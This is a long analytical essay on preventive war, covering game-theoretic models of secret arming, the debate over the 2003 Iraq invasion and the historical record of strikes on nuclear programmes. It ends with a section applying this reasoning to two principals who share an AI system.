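(1 − p)E ≤ k

or, equivalently, when p is at least 1 − k/E. If E is 0.4 and k is 0.1, a 75% chance of detection is enough. If the weapons cost only 0.02, the rival would need a 95% chance of detecting them. Cheap weapons that bring a large advantage are the hardest to deter in this way.

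### Secret arming and mistaken attacks

When detection is worse than this, neither state can settle on one course of action. If the target were sure to arm, the rival would attack even without proof, and arming would be pointless. If the target were sure not to arm, the rival would never attack without proof, and the target could profit by arming in secret. In equilibrium, each state's choice has to be unpredictable to the other. The target arms with probability q, and the rival responds to a lack of proof by keeping the peace with probability r:

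q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)E/C)

r = k / ((1 − p)E)

The value of r makes the target's average gain from arming, (1 − p)rE, equal to the cost of arming. A rival without proof gives up C if it attacks, and loses E if it keeps the peace with a target that turns out to be arming, so it should attack when it thinks the chance of arming is greater than C/E. The value of q keeps the rival's estimate of that chance at exactly C/E, where it does equally well by attacking or keeping the peace.

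Suppose that E is 0.4, C is 0.2, k is 0.1, and the rival has an even chance of detecting arming. Then the target arms with probability q = 2/3, and a rival without proof attacks with probability r = 1/2. In twelve such confrontations, the target will arm in eight on average. The rival will find proof in four of those and attack. It will have no proof in the remaining eight confrontations, and the target will be arming in four of them. The rival cannot tell those four from the others and attacks in two of each. That makes eight wars (67% of the confrontations), two of which (25%) are against a target that was not arming. In two other confrontations, the target gets its weapons without a fight.

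Debs and Monteiro call an attack on a state that is not arming "mistaken". They reject "accidental" because the rival attacks on purpose and its decision is reasonable given what it knows. The table shows how the outcome changes with how well the rival can detect arming.

| Chance of detecting arms | Target arms | Rival attacks if it has no proof | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
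| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | No wars |

Better detection at first makes the target arm more often, because finding no proof becomes stronger evidence that it has not armed. The rival therefore attacks less often without proof, and a target that escapes detection is safer. The rate of war falls slowly, to about 60% just below the threshold, and then drops to zero. The drop is sudden because both states in the game know E, C, k and p exactly. Real governments lack that knowledge, so the change would probably be more gradual. The example still suggests that monitoring good enough to deter arming is much more useful than monitoring that only catches some of it.

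The possibility of secret arming makes the rival worse off without helping the target. On average, the target's gain from arming equals the cost of its weapons, so it would do as well if it could not arm at all. The political scientist William Spaniel points out that the rival does no better on average than if it attacked every time.

In the model from Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty*, by contrast, doubt about how far power will shift makes war less likely. Debs and Monteiro's game instead involves doubt about what the other government has decided to do, and the target is tempted to arm because it might go unnoticed.

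These results pose another problem for statistical tests that use observed shifts in power. If the threat of attack stops a state from arming, the data will show neither a power shift nor a war, even though a preventive motive determined the outcome. If a state attacks a target that was not arming, the data will show a war with no shift before it.

### Strikes that last longer

Debs and Monteiro also analyse a version of the game that can continue indefinitely. In this version, a preventive war stops the target from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. They call N the effectiveness of the war. A more effective war causes no greater losses when it is fought, but it brings more periods of safety, so the losses per safe period are lower.

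A higher N makes war possible in more situations, because a strike becomes worthwhile even against a target that would gain less by arming. Within those situations, the rival is willing to act on weaker suspicion, so the target arms less often. War becomes less likely as a result, but a larger share of the wars are mistaken.

Lowering C in the two-period example has a similar effect. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and detection stays at 50%, the target arms in only four confrontations out of ten. The rival finds proof in two of them and attacks. It has no proof in the other eight, two of which involve a target that is arming, and it attacks in half of them, as before. War therefore occurs in six confrontations out of ten, or 60% instead of 67%, and three of the six wars are mistaken. The rival attacks without proof at the same rate because that rate depends on E, k and p, which have not changed,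 but it finds proof less often because the target arms less often.

### Paying the target not to arm

In the two-period game, the rival makes its offer after the target has decided whether to arm, so it cannot reward restraint. In the longer game, it can make a concession in every period for as long as it sees no proof of arming. Debs and Monteiro find that this arrangement can fail even if both states are very patient, although patience usually makes such arrangements easier to keep because future rewards count for more. A patient target also cares more about the lasting advantage that weapons would bring, so it may demand larger concessions. The rival can compare its losses from years of concessions with its losses from a war that would remove the danger, and the need for concessions, for N periods.

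Spaniel is more optimistic that payment can prevent arming. If the rival offers the target nearly as much as it would receive after arming, the target has no reason to arm even in secret, and it matters less whether the rival can detect weapons. The payment can be smaller if weapons are expensive. He thinks inspectors help partly by closing off the cheapest places to build a weapon, which makes one more expensive to build.

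In the example with 50% detection, inspections that doubled k from 0.1 to 0.2 would prevent war without payment, even if they did not improve detection. With a smaller increase in k, the rival might still have to pay, but it could afford to. Spaniel concludes that a target can benefit when arming becomes more expensive, because its promise not to arm becomes believable enough for the rival to pay for it.

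### Iraq as a mistaken preventive war

Debs and Monteiro built their theory with the invasion of Iraq in mind. The United States invaded in March 2003, saying Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. After the war it became clear that Iraq had none. Many scholars blamed misperception or deceit, but in a summary of their article Debs and Monteiro argue that the war can be explained without assuming that either government was irrational.

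On their account, E was large because a nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam Hussein from American attempts to overthrow him. C seemed small because American forces had easily defeated Iraq in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American officials more afraid of Iraqi weapons, which they thought might reach terrorists, and less confident that intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. In the model's terms, E rose and p fell, and both changes make war more likely. The same reasoning is meant to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which could have done far more damage in return.

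Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, add that American dominance after the Cold War had a similar effect. The United States could attack most non-nuclear states without risking war with another great power. It also had more freedom of action to lose if one of those states acquired nuclear weapons. This helps explain why the United States would fight a preventive war against a much weaker state. It might have lost the ability to coerce Iraq, even though it was in no danger of being overtaken.

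Debs and Monteiro say the invasion applied the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which holds that the government should treat some unlikely but terrible threats as certain. In their model, a state should attack without proof if the chance that the target is arming exceeds C/E, the cost of the war divided by the loss the state would suffer if the target armed. Attacking on a 1% chance therefore makes sense only if that loss would be at least a hundred times the cost of the war. If the loss were that large, the state had a 50% chance of detecting arming, and the weapons cost the target half as much as the war would cost the state, about 98% of the state's preventive wars would be mistaken.

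In the game, an innocent target never produces proof of guilt, so a mistaken war always follows from a lack of evidence. In 2003, however, American officials presented specific evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes, and much of that evidence turned out to be false. The model can explain why a government might attack when it cannot rule out a hidden programme, but not why it might attack when it wrongly believes it has found one.

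### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Before Debs and Monteiro's article appeared, David Lake had argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that bargaining theory could explain only part of the Iraq War. He accepts that Iraq's inability to commit itself was a real problem. But he thinks that Washington and Baghdad were misinformed because they deluded themselves, and that the Bush administration's belief that Saddam was uniquely evil made the commitment problem impossible to solve. He calls for a new theory of war based on how people actually form beliefs.

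Debs and Monteiro posted a summary of their article on The Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. In a response, Lake agreed that it is hard to prove a negative but objected that Saddam had not tried. Saddam had concealed his intentions and actions throughout the 1990s, and Lake thinks he did so partly because he wanted Iran and potential rebels among Iraq's Shia majority to believe he might still have the weapons. The ambiguity was meant to deter them, but it also alarmed the United States.

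Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this cannot explain why war came in 2003. They also think his strategy was risky but not irrational. He hoped that Russia or France would prevent an invasion, and that if they didn't, enough American casualties would turn the public against the war.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) gives a different reason for Iraq's evasiveness. Iraq's leaders, under international sanctions, had to decide how much to admit about their past programmes. Further revelations made it unlikely that the sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. The government also had trouble controlling its own officials. According to the Belfer Center's notice of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards.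 In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, yet Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide.

This history is a bigger problem for the model than Saddam's wish to deter Iran. The model treats the target as a single actor that either arms or does not, and nothing it does afterwards can make it look guiltier. Iraq had cheated before, and destroying the weapons in secret left it with less evidence that it had stopped. If officials did not carry out Saddam's order, outsiders could mistake even a sincere decision to cooperate for deception.

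### How sure American officials were

Lake's second objection is that the administration lacked the uncertainty on which the model depends. By 2002, he writes, everyone in it was certain that Iraq was developing the weapons. A government that is sure its target is arming will attack whenever E exceeds C, so doubt about whether it could detect arms would not help explain the war. We would still need to explain why officials were so sure and why Saddam did not give in when war was almost certain, and Lake thinks bargaining theory can explain neither.

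Debs and Monteiro argue that American officials were uncertain, unable to rule out an existing programme and doubtful that they would catch a future one in time. They accept that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no weapons. But they point out that support for the war extended far beyond the administration, which would be surprising if the war seemed reasonable only because of the administration's peculiar beliefs.

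They also reject Lake's claim that their theory is about information rather than commitment. Iraq could not commit itself to never building a nuclear weapon, but if the United States had been sure of detecting any attempt, the threat of attack would have deterred Iraq from trying. When a state chooses whether to arm, its inability to commit itself leads to war only if the arming can be hidden.

Lake's last objection is that the administration misjudged C. It counted the war as effective if it removed Saddam, and did not plan for the disorder that might follow. Lake suspects that it avoided realistic estimates because they would have reduced public support. Debs and Monteiro reply that misperceptions were not necessary for the war and therefore did not really cause it. But their model shows only that a war of this kind could happen without misperception. If an honest estimate of the cost of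 occupying Iraq would have put C above E, this war did depend on misperception.

### The last weeks before the invasion

Spaniel questions whether imperfect information caused the war. He accepts that it may explain the confrontation until February 2003, while Saddam was obstructing inspectors and had reason to think the United States was bluffing. By the middle of that month, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait and the threat was real. Saddam then began to cooperate. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later wrote that the Iraqis had become "almost frantic" in submitting material and finding people to interview. Spaniel argues that if the United States had mainly wanted information, it would have started to negotiate at this point instead of invading the next month.

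Debs and Monteiro answer that Blix was defending himself in a memoir, and that his reports to the United Nations had been ambiguous up to the war. They add that even if American officials had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, their fear of missing a later one might have been enough to cause war.

The first reply is reasonable, because even a few weeks of free access can leave inspectors with open questions. The second makes the theory hard to test, since no inspection in 2003 could have removed a fear about later years. It also leaves out what further inspections might have achieved. By Spaniel's reasoning, inspectors who stayed in Iraq would have made a new programme more expensive, and in Debs and Monteiro's own model they would have made one easier to detect. Either effect could have helped deter Iraq from restarting its programme. Anyone who still thinks invasion was the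 better choice would have to argue that the inspections would soon have ended or that Iraq would have learned to evade them. Neither fear was absurd, since Iraq had kept inspectors out for nearly four years before agreeing in September 2002 to readmit them.

Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* compares the Iraq war with the Allies' demand for Germany's unconditional surrender in the Second World War. It argues that in both cases the belief that no deal would be enforceable worked against a negotiated settlement. That belief is a better explanation than doubt about Iraq's current weapons for why the United States took little interest in Iraq's late cooperation. Another inspection report was of little use to a government that wanted to remove the regime because it would never trust it.

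### Whether weapons were the reason

All of these arguments assume that the United States invaded mainly because of the weapons Iraq might build. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. The security school accepts this assumption, while the hegemony school holds that the United States invaded to preserve and extend its dominance, including by spreading liberal government. In one version of the hegemony view, the United States wanted to restore its reputation for strength after 11 September and could do so only by winning a war, so no concession by Iraq would have been enough.

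If the hegemony school is right, the war was not preventive in Levy's sense, and better information about Iraqi weapons would not have stopped it. The decision to invade while inspectors were gaining access fits this explanation, but it also fits an administration that was convinced of Iraq's guilt, as Lake believes, or one that feared a future programme. The public case for war cannot show which explanation is right either, because a government with other aims would still have had reason to talk about weapons.

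In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann concludes that the American debate of 2002 and 2003 failed to challenge the case for overthrowing Saddam, although information exposing the weakness of that case was available at the time. The detection probability in Debs and Monteiro's model therefore accounts for only part of what went wrong. A government can have evidence against its fears and still give it too little weight, so better surveillance of a rival will help only if the people deciding on war are willing to believe the results.

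## The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is probably the closest real case to the power shift in the bargaining models. The shift is large, and rivals expect it and can roughly estimate its timing. It would also take the state across the kind of military threshold that Levy thinks is most likely to provoke an attack. If fear of decline often led states to strike first, nuclear programmes should have been attacked often. Yet Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

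### How many programmes came under attack

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the known attacks on nuclear facilities and the cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Their statistical study covers 1941 to 2000, and they later added the Syrian raid.

Most of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann describes the main ones in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied aircraft bombed it in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war of 1980–88. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991. By 2007, attackers had hit the nuclear programmes of four countries: Germany,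 Iraq, Iran and Syria.

A government already at war takes on little extra risk by attacking a reactor. The wartime raids are therefore weak evidence on whether fear of decline can lead a state to start a conflict, and the two peacetime strikes matter more.

Converting these counts into rates requires the total number of programmes. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) count more than two dozen states that have at some time had an active nuclear programme with a military component. If the total is about 25 and includes the four above, attackers had hit 16% of programmes by 2007, including 8% in peacetime.

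The rate per pair of states is lower, because a programme usually has several potential attackers and most of them do nothing. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, list the states that each country with a programme saw as direct threats. Algeria had two (Libya and Morocco), Australia had two (China and Indonesia), and Argentina had none. The table uses an average of two per programme, which is only a guess. Its last row uses the pairs in which, according to Fuhrmann, one state struck or considered striking the other's programme when the two were not at war.

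| What is counted | Total | Struck in peacetime before 2025 | Struck in peacetime by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | About 25 | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Pairs of a programme and an adversary, assuming two adversaries each | About 50 | 2 (4%) | 4 (8%) |
| Pairs in which one side is known to have considered a strike | 14 | 2 (14%) | 4 (29%) |

The final column adds the Israeli and US attacks on Iran, which count as one programme but two pairs. The ten pairs in the last row that never led to a strike are Egypt and Libya against Israel; India and Pakistan against each other; the Soviet Union against South Africa and China; the United States against the Soviet Union, China and North Korea; and South Korea against North Korea. Governments can keep an abandoned plan secret more easily than a bombing, so the true share of plans that led to strikes is probably lower than 29%.

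The risk in any one year is smaller still. The Algerian, Argentine and Australian programmes lasted about twelve years on average. If that were typical, the 50 pairs would have had a combined 600 years in which a strike could occur, and the chance of a given adversary striking in a given year would be about 0.7%.

Two later American attacks on Iraq are hard to classify as peacetime or wartime strikes. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and in December 1998 it bombed Iraq with Britain. If these count as peacetime strikes, the number of pairs before 2025 rises from two to four, but the number of programmes stays the same because Iraq is already on the list.

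The number of attacks is much higher if sabotage, cyber attacks and assassinations are included. Using this broader definition, a researcher writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, identified 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassinations were the most common kind. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes, about a third of all programmes. Governments have therefore used some kind of force against a rival's nuclear work much more often than they have bombed it. Killing a scientist may serve the same purpose as an air raid, with a lower risk of war.

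### Which programmes attract attention

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in an early version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, concluded that states attack nuclear programmes when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting nuclear weapons. The threat seems greater when the two states have a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme has a highly authoritarian government, and when the two have very different foreign policy interests.

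The result for violent conflict is statistically strong, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The published estimate, in Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, but this confirms only the calculation. Some of the association is unsurprising, because many of the attacks came during wars, when the two states were already fighting.

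The result for authoritarian governments has a similar weakness. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was a non-democracy, and no one attacked Australia, Britain, France or India when they considered or built nuclear weapons. But several of these democracies were allies of the states best able to attack them. The United States probably would not have bombed British laboratories in the early 1950s even if Britain had not been a democracy.

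The 2009 paper's most surprising finding is that neither the prospect of retaliation nor of international condemnation deterred attackers. Fuhrmann's own case histories seem to contradict it. He writes that American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant. He acknowledges in a note that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis. With so few attacks, however, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. The likely consequences may also matter mainly at the last step, when a government that already considers the threat serious decides whether to act.

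### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel knew that Iraq was buying a large research reactor, Osirak, from France. Correll recounts in a history of the raid that France agreed in 1978 to supply highly enriched uranium suitable for weapons, and refused an Israeli request to send a lower-grade fuel. In April 1979 saboteurs in France destroyed two reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq, delaying the project by six months. Many people blamed Israeli intelligence. Iranian aircraft hit the reactor in September 1980 but did little damage.

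The evidence that Iraq would use Osirak to make bombs was less clear. France had sold the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not trust these arrangements. After the raid he said that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed.

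Israel could also strike with fairly little effort and risk, because most of what it feared depended on one building and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The raid in June 1981 destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Many governments condemned it, but Iraq did not go to war over it.

In 2007 Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and it was not yet operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined. He later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it with "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would create "severe blowback". Israel carried out the strike that September.

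Both leaders thought the strike would work, so military difficulty cannot explain their disagreement. Israel had fought Syria repeatedly and lay within easy reach of its missiles, whereas a Syrian bomb would have been a more distant problem for the United States. Bush had also invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, so another attack based on American intelligence would have been hard to defend. Few leaders criticised Israel's raid, and Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to hide what had been there from inspectors. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

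### Three times the United States held back

The United States had more to lose from the first Soviet bomb than from any later one, because it was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949. Most American intelligence analysts had expected that test around 1953. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly rejected preventive war in June 1950.

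A limited raid on the Soviet programme was hardly possible. American planners knew little about where the key plants were, and the Soviet army could have responded by advancing into Western Europe. To prevent the shift in power, the United States would have had to fight another world war only a few years after the last one. An attack before 1949 would have faced no nuclear retaliation, but the American arsenal was then small and most of the army had gone home.

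The Chinese programme was more vulnerable. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking it in the early 1960s, when it appeared that China might soon become the fifth nuclear power. He worried that a communist government with a bomb would behave more aggressively. His officials discussed sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities, but they also feared the military consequences. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

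The 1994 crisis arose after the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The risk was considerable because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, under which the United States and its allies would supply reactors less suited to weapons work and North Korea would stay in the treaty. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

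| Decision | Past war between the two? | Main expected cost of a strike | Struck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Condemnation | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Yes | Syrian retaliation | Yes |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | No | Political damage | No |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1940s and 1950s | No major war | A world war | No |
| United States and China, 1961–64 | Yes, in Korea | A wider war in Asia | No |
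| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Yes, in Korea | A second Korean war | No |

China and North Korea both fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's profile of a likely target, because each had fought the United States and had an authoritarian government. The profile is better at identifying the programmes that a rival will consider attacking than those it will attack. In these cases, the danger that leaders expected from a strike distinguishes strikes from restraint better than the profile does. However, six decisions are too few to establish a rule, and leaders who have already decided to wait have reason to emphasise the dangers of acting.

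The outcomes can also depend on a single leader's decision. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the strike might well have led to war between India and Pakistan, in which case the record would include a large preventive war over a nuclear programme.

The Soviet Union became a far more dangerous opponent once it had the bomb, and an attack on North Korea is much riskier now than it was in 1994. These cases therefore do not support the idea that restraint was safe because the feared shift in power was harmless. But neither country, nor China, has used a nuclear weapon in war. Begin's forecast about Iraq may have been as wrong as the gloomiest American forecasts about China, and it cannot be tested because Iraq never got the bomb.

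### Programmes that never began

The rates in the first table cover only programmes that existed. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro argue that the threat of attack has kept some states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In their theory, a state is willing to build them only if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally to deal with it. It can do so only if its army is strong enough, or an ally committed enough, to deter a preventive attack. Robert Powell notes in his endorsement of the book that weak states without a great power's protection have never acquired them.

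If this is right, most of the programmes on record belonged to states that had some reason to think they would be safe. A low rate of attack among them would understate the danger of starting a programme without protection.

Suppose that 40 states want the bomb, and half of them have a strong army or a powerful ally. Those 20 all start programmes, and nobody attacks them. Of the other 20, 15 expect an attack and never begin. Five take the risk, and their rivals strike four of them. A researcher would find 25 programmes and four attacks, a rate of 16%. But an unprotected state that started a programme had an 80% chance of being attacked, and 19 of the 40 states were either deterred or struck.

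The researcher would find the same 25 programmes and four attacks even if those fifteen states had never wanted the bomb, and many states probably never did. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." To count a state as deterred, a historian needs evidence that its leaders wanted nuclear weapons and decided against them because they feared an attack. But governments rarely leave clear records of plans they never began.

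Monteiro and Debs include Argentina's programme of 1968–90 in their data, but they find no adversary against whom it wanted a bomb. Its secret enrichment plant, discovered in 1983, was enriching uranium to a level far below what weapons need, and Argentina cooperated with Brazil, its supposed rival. Other states therefore had little reason to attack. Excluding such harmless programmes would raise the measured rate of attack. For this reason, and because of the hidden deterrence, 8% or 12% underestimates the risk for a weak state that openly seeks a bomb against a strong enemy.

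Pakistan fits the argument less well, because it was weaker than India and still built the bomb. Debs and Monteiro group it with China, Israel, North Korea and others as states with loose allies, meaning allies strong enough to discourage an attack but not reliable enough to replace a nuclear arsenal. This is plausible, but "loose" can be interpreted flexibly. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could agree on how well protected each state was before they knew whether it had built the bomb.

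### Whether the 1981 raid delayed Iraq

Supporters of preventive strikes often cite the raid on Osirak because Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but evidence that came out of Iraq after 2003 has weakened their case. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

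Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear effort seems to have been half-hearted. According to CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank, Saddam thought Iraq should have nuclear weapons at some point and hoped the Osirak reactor would help, but he had not ordered a full programme. CNAS quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of Iraqi work at that time as "both directionless and disorganized". She also concludes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later, uninspected reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons there. The reactor was also badly designed for a weapons programme, as The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* points out.

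Afterwards Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. According to the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, the loss of the reactor had compelled Iraq to do this by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Braut-Hegghammer judges that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps judge the Osirak raid more favourably. They found that some past strikes caused modest delays to the target's nuclear programme. As a side effect, the Osirak raid also led France to refuse to help Iraq's programme afterwards. If a state depends on foreign suppliers, the publicity from a strike can set its programme back more than the physical damage does.

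The two views can both be right, because a raid can delay a weapons programme and also make one more likely. Suppose that without the raid, Iraq had a 30% chance of starting a serious programme in 1981, which would have produced a bomb in eight years. Suppose the raid raised that chance to 80% but lengthened the work to eleven years. The raid would then have reduced the chance of an Iraqi bomb from 30% to zero between 1989 and 1992, and raised it from 30% to 80% after that. Whether the raid succeeded would depend on what happened before 1992, and the Gulf War interrupted Iraq's programme in 1991.

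These figures are invented, and the main dispute is over how likely Iraq was to have gone ahead without the raid. Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb. By 1982 he was losing ground in a long war with Iran, and Israel already had nuclear weapons, so some of the growth in Iraq's programme might have happened anyway. But the programme changed from a drifting effort to a determined one soon after the raid, and Iraqi sources connect the two, so the raid probably contributed to the change.

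The effect of a strike may depend most on the stage of the programme. In the Belfer Center policy summary *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with only a few facilities may find it too expensive to start again. A state halfway to producing its own nuclear material might give up or start again. One that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria in 2007 was close to the first group. It has not rebuilt the reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway.

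A strike on a nuclear programme is most likely to succeed early, when the evidence about the target's intentions is weakest. If the attacker waits for better evidence, the programme will be more advanced and a strike less useful. In the hidden-arming model, a larger share of wars were mistaken when strikes were more effective, because the attacker would act on weaker suspicion.

Wartime strikes have done worse than peacetime ones. In 1991 the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks almost unopposed, but many of their bombs missed, and some nuclear facilities survived because the coalition did not know they existed.

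### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012, when newspapers were often discussing the possible bombing of Iran, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack less likely than the coverage implied. Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. It had spread its facilities over many sites, might have others that nobody knew about, and had the expertise to rebuild. Their forecast held for thirteen years, but one of its premises had changed by the time it failed. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other's territory in April and October 2024.

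Before the attack, the IAEA had verified that Iran held 408 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the online commentary *The Smart Bomb Trap*. That level is far above what civilian reactors need and a short step from weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and Iran replied that it would open another enrichment site.

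Neither the uranium nor the violation proved that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they believed it had not. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, claimed that Iran could produce a bomb within months, which was compatible with what inspectors knew. He also claimed that Iran had taken new steps towards a bomb, but this rested on Israeli intelligence that outsiders could not check.

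Israel attacked on 13 June, hitting nuclear sites and missile forces and killing senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordo and Natanz and facilities at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

The bombs clearly hit and damaged their targets, but the extent of the damage is disputed. President Trump said that they had "obliterated" the sites, while a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. In July the Pentagon said the delay was one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA that month, so inspectors could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. *The Smart Bomb Trap* calls the attack on Fordo a tactical success that failed in its real purpose of ensuring that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon.

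The Israeli government called its attack pre-emptive. "Preventive" fits better, because even on Netanyahu's account the danger was a weapon that Iran might have months later, not an Iranian attack expected within days.

It is less obvious that Israel was declining. In the year before it attacked Iran in June 2025, it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, so in most respects the balance of power was moving in its favour. But Israel feared that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, which could have cancelled many of these gains, and Iran's temporary weakness made a strike less risky than it had been for years. A government can therefore have a preventive motive while its general position is improving. In a study that measured only overall power, the June 2025 strike would count as an attack by the rising side.

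The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute with Iran, and a new war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. The war adds another attack to the record but no new programme, so the rate per programme stays at about 12%. How far it counts as a counterproliferation strike depends on how much the remaining nuclear material mattered to the decision to attack, compared with other aims such as destroying missiles or bringing down the government.

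Iran was also Braut-Hegghammer's example in 2011 of a state advanced enough for an attack to backfire. It could already enrich uranium, but its leaders did not seem to agree on building a bomb, and she warned that a strike might push them towards one. It will probably take years to learn whether she was right, because Iraq needed about ten years after the 1981 strike to reach the nuclear threshold, and much of the world did not know how close it had come until after the Gulf War.

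## What the record implies for principals who share an AI

Israel could stop Iraq's reactor only from outside, whereas partners who build an AI system together each have some control over it from the start and can use that control against the others.

Suppose two companies or governments agree on what a shared AI should pursue and how far it should favour each of them when their wishes conflict. Later, one of them expects to lose influence, perhaps because it runs the data centres and its partner is building data centres of its own. It can keep the agreement and risk worse terms in a few years, or break it while it still can. A declining state faces a similar choice, but the partners may have weaker or stronger reasons to defect than states have to fight.

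### How a shared system's priorities can shift

Influence over a shared system can change because one principal grows richer or learns to manage without the other. Less obviously, a good agreement may itself shift influence from one principal to another, according to Critch's work.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second policy because each expects to win the bet.

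Under the general rule, the system likewise multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the system has since observed. Suppose two principals start with equal weights. One thinks a certain event has an 80% chance of happening each year, and the other thinks it has a 40% chance. If the event happens once, the weights become 2 to 1. If it happens five years in a row, they become 32 to 1, and the second principal has 3% of the total.

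The second principal did not expect this when it signed. By its own forecast, its share had a 40% chance of falling to 33% after the first year and a 60% chance of rising to 75%, for an average of 58%. The first principal also expected its own share to average 58%. Under this rule, a principal never expects its share to fall, as long as it still holds the beliefs the system uses to judge it. It may regret the agreement after losing several bets, but it has no reason to think that waiting will make things worse, and so no preventive motive.

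This changes if the principal decides its old forecast was wrong. Suppose the second principal accepts the 80% figure after the first year, while the system still judges it by the 40% figure. The principal's share is now 33%, and it expects that share to average 28% a year later. The mathematics allows for learning that the principals foresaw when they made the agreement, but people also change their minds in ways they did not foresee.

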